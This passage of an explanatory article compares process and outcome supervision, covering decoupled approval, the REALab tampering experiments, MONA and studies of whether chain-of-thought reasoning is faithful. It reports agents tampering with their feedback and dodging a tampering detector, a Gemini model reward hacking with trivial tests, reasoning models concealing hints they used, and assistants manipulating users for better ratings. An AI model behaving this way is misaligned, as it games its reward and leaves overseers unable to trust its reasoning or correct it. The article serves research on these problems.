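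GSM8K could not be used to study whether a model would influence its grader, since the only actions are reasoning steps and none of them can affect the person or program grading them. PRM-RL came closest to the required set-up because it treated each step as a separate episode and chose it by its own score, so a step gained nothing from the scores of later ones.

For a formal version of the argument, the paper refers to two earlier works from DeepMind. In one of them, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separated the action that a system performs from the action on which it receives feedback. In state s, the system performs an action a, which leads to a new state s′. It also draws a second action, k, from the same policy and asks a supervisor how good k would be. The score it receives is

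d = δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of k and c(s′) is whatever tampering has added. Training then makes k more or less likely according to d, and leaves a alone. If a was an act of tampering, c(s′) may be large, but it adds the same amount whichever k the system happened to draw. On average, its effect on the policy π cancels out:

E[ c(s′) · ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ c(s′) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ] = 0.

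The two averages separate because the system draws a and k independently. The second average is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a bonus that is the same for every action can't raise them all.

The researchers tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback score, so an agent can change its score by moving a block. The table shows how often agents tampered and how many points they really earned.

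| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval alone. The approval score already accounted for long-term effects, so agents trained on it learned only from the score for each action and had no reason to set up tampering for later. They still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling reduced the rate to that of an agent that gained nothing from moving the blocks. Penalising tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed. The 2022 paper raises the same objection to fixing outcome measures one loophole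 at a time, which works only for tampering people can detect.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. This fails if an action raises the supervisor's opinion of that action in particular, as when an assistant persuades a user that persuasion is helpful. The researchers consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. Their supervisor was also unrealistically good, because it was a network trained with access to the true rewards. The companion paper, *REALab* (2020), notes that the blocks are less involved in the agent's task than human supervisors are in real life, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation.

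### OpenAI's claim about alignment

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cited the DeepMind study and drew a stronger conclusion. According to OpenAI, process supervision has an "important alignment benefit" because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process, which is also harder to scrutinise.

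In its announcement, OpenAI also made an argument about companies' incentives. A safety method that makes a model less capable imposes an "alignment tax", and companies under pressure to release the best model may refuse to adopt it. In the experiment by Lightman and colleagues, a model trained on step feedback had selected more correct answers, so OpenAI described the tax as negative, at least in mathematics. If this held elsewhere, developers could have a method that made models both more capable and more aligned. OpenAI said it was unknown how far the results would generalise.

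The experiment supports the claim about capability better than the claim about alignment, because it measured how often reward models chose solutions with correct final answers. The alignment benefit is inferred from how the method works. If people reward steps they approve of, the model should learn to write such steps. This doesn't show that the model also reasons in the way they approve of.

The DeepMind results don't show a negative alignment tax, where the safer method also performs better. Process and outcome feedback gave similar final-answer error with 96 attempts per problem. With a single attempt, training on written solutions did worse than training on final answers, and it also required people to write far more.

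### MONA

Google DeepMind later developed the tampering argument into a training method, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow, so an early action can become more likely because it makes later rewards easier to get. MONA prevents this by training each action only on its immediate reward. That would normally make the system short-sighted, so an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement before the results are known.

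In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but very simple tests, for example with the same expected output every time, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the training reward was lower but the programs were better.

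Both versions in this experiment received feedback on each step. The ordinary version failed because the reward for the finished code also reinforced the easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that rewarding each step does not necessarily prevent reward hacking if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. This counts against reading the 2022 study as showing that feedback on steps is enough to make a system safer.

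The approval score must also not depend on actual outcomes. When the researchers based it on the results of running a fixed copy of the model to the end of the task, reward hacking returned. They rule out several automatic methods of labelling steps, including the one Havrilla and colleagues used, because those labels depend on whether sampled continuations succeed.

By the same standard, ORM-RL would offer little protection against tampering, because the ORM estimates the chance of a successful outcome. Yet SFT with ORM-RL had the lowest trace error in the DeepMind study. A method can therefore have low trace error without protecting against tampering.

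MONA does not prevent a bad action that earns a high reward in a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected outputs of the tests. It can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players in 2016 but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could still detect and correct.

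### What happens between the steps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that supervising the steps a system prints doesn't show what it does between them. He imagines an AI designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It thinks for a while, prints its next step, waits for that step to be carried out, and thinks again, while people audit some of the printouts. The developers hope the printouts describe everything important the system is doing, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. The system could be planning something quite different and printing whatever the auditors like to see.

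Byrnes concluded that in one version of the proposal, the safety comes from never training the system on the real-world consequences of its actions. If an action brings the system money or influence, that success can't reinforce the action, because the training signal comes only from a judgement made in advance. This would be true even if the system had spent five hours thinking in private. On this view, the protection doesn't depend on the quality or honesty of the written steps, so the 2022 experiment measured a side benefit.

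To reduce the risk of hidden planning, Stuhlmüller and Byun want Ought's version of process supervision to limit the unseen computation within each step. Byrnes agrees that this would make a system safer but doubts that a system limited this way could do much useful work.

He also thinks a capable system could form long-term aims even if its training never directly rewarded them. Farquhar and colleagues similarly accept that, although MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking, a model might still attempt it for other reasons.

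Byrnes's other main objection is that process supervision would make systems less capable. An auditor who sees one step of an aircraft design, such as an email asking a supplier how it tempers its bolts, may not be able to tell whether it is an excellent idea or a waste of time without repeating much of the project. *MONA* includes a proof that if the approval score equals the results an expert could expect to achieve after each action, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. But the proof assumes that the overseer can estimate those results accurately, which Byrnes doubts.

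### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Uesato and colleagues warn that a model's written steps may not represent its internal reasoning, a concern that applies particularly where deception is possible. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. Trace error does not measure faithfulness, because an explanation can be true without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

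Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into exam-style questions. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Uesato co-wrote the underlying paper.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

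Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reader can tell which steps in a model's solution mattered. They sampled 50 continuations from each point in a solution and counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry solution, two steps looked almost the same because the model began both by considering whether there was an error. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while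 the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then trained language models to pick out the consequential steps, which made up about 2% of the total. Among the steps these models ranked highest (the top 0.5%), 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% were in solutions with right answers. They see this as a warning for process reward models, which score steps by their text.

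That warning doesn't undermine the measurement of trace error, because DeepMind's raters judged whether a step was correct, not whether it influenced the model. An answer can also depend on a step that changes no probabilities when written down, such as part of a logical formula that the model would work out every time.

The main reply to these findings is that models may be more faithful when they need to write out their reasoning. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but may be able to make a long chain of difficult inferences only by writing them out. Du and colleagues cite research that supports this, and their own results are consistent with it. Nearly all solutions to hard competition problems had at least one consequential step, while a smaller share of solutions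 to GSM8K problems did. However, their models were much newer than Chinchilla, and the 2022 models may have relied more on their written steps.

Models can be trained directly for faithfulness, but it is hard to verify that the training worked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such training improves the measure it targets but may not improve others. Researchers also worry that rewarding a model for its written reasoning may make that reasoning less informative to the people overseeing the model.

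### Why mathematics might understate the difference

Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to differ less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a word problem usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings than an honest one.

The argument by Wen and colleagues that training on outcomes favours sound reasoning would then imply that it favours unsound reasoning. The table shows two invented cases in which half of a model's attempts are sound at first. In each round, a filter keeps the successful attempts, and the model learns to reproduce their mix of sound and unsound reasoning exactly.

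| Setting | Success rate, sound or honest | Success rate, unsound or manipulative | Sound share after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 90% | 30% | 75% | 99.6% |
| User ratings | 70% | 85% | 45% | 27% |

The same training procedure almost eliminates bad reasoning in one setting and makes it the norm in the other. If real tasks resemble the second setting, judging steps directly has a larger advantage than the gap in trace error on GSM8K suggests.

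But GSM8K can't confirm this, because almost any result would have been compatible with the authors' view. A large gap would have counted as direct evidence for process-based feedback, and a small one could be explained by mathematics being an easy case. A small gap would also be expected if process-based feedback had little advantage anywhere.

Feedback on steps, like feedback on outcomes, could get worse outside mathematics. DeepMind's raters had a reference solution and looked for errors in arithmetic and simple logic. Someone judging an assistant's advice has no reference solution, and manipulation that raises overall ratings might also raise the rating of each step. The advantage of process-based feedback depends on how easily raters can be misled about steps and about outcomes, which the study measured only for grade-school problems.

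MONA's programming experiment checks part of the 2022 paper's expectation, because easy tests helped earn a high reward for the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited this, in line with that expectation, even though the tests had their own score.
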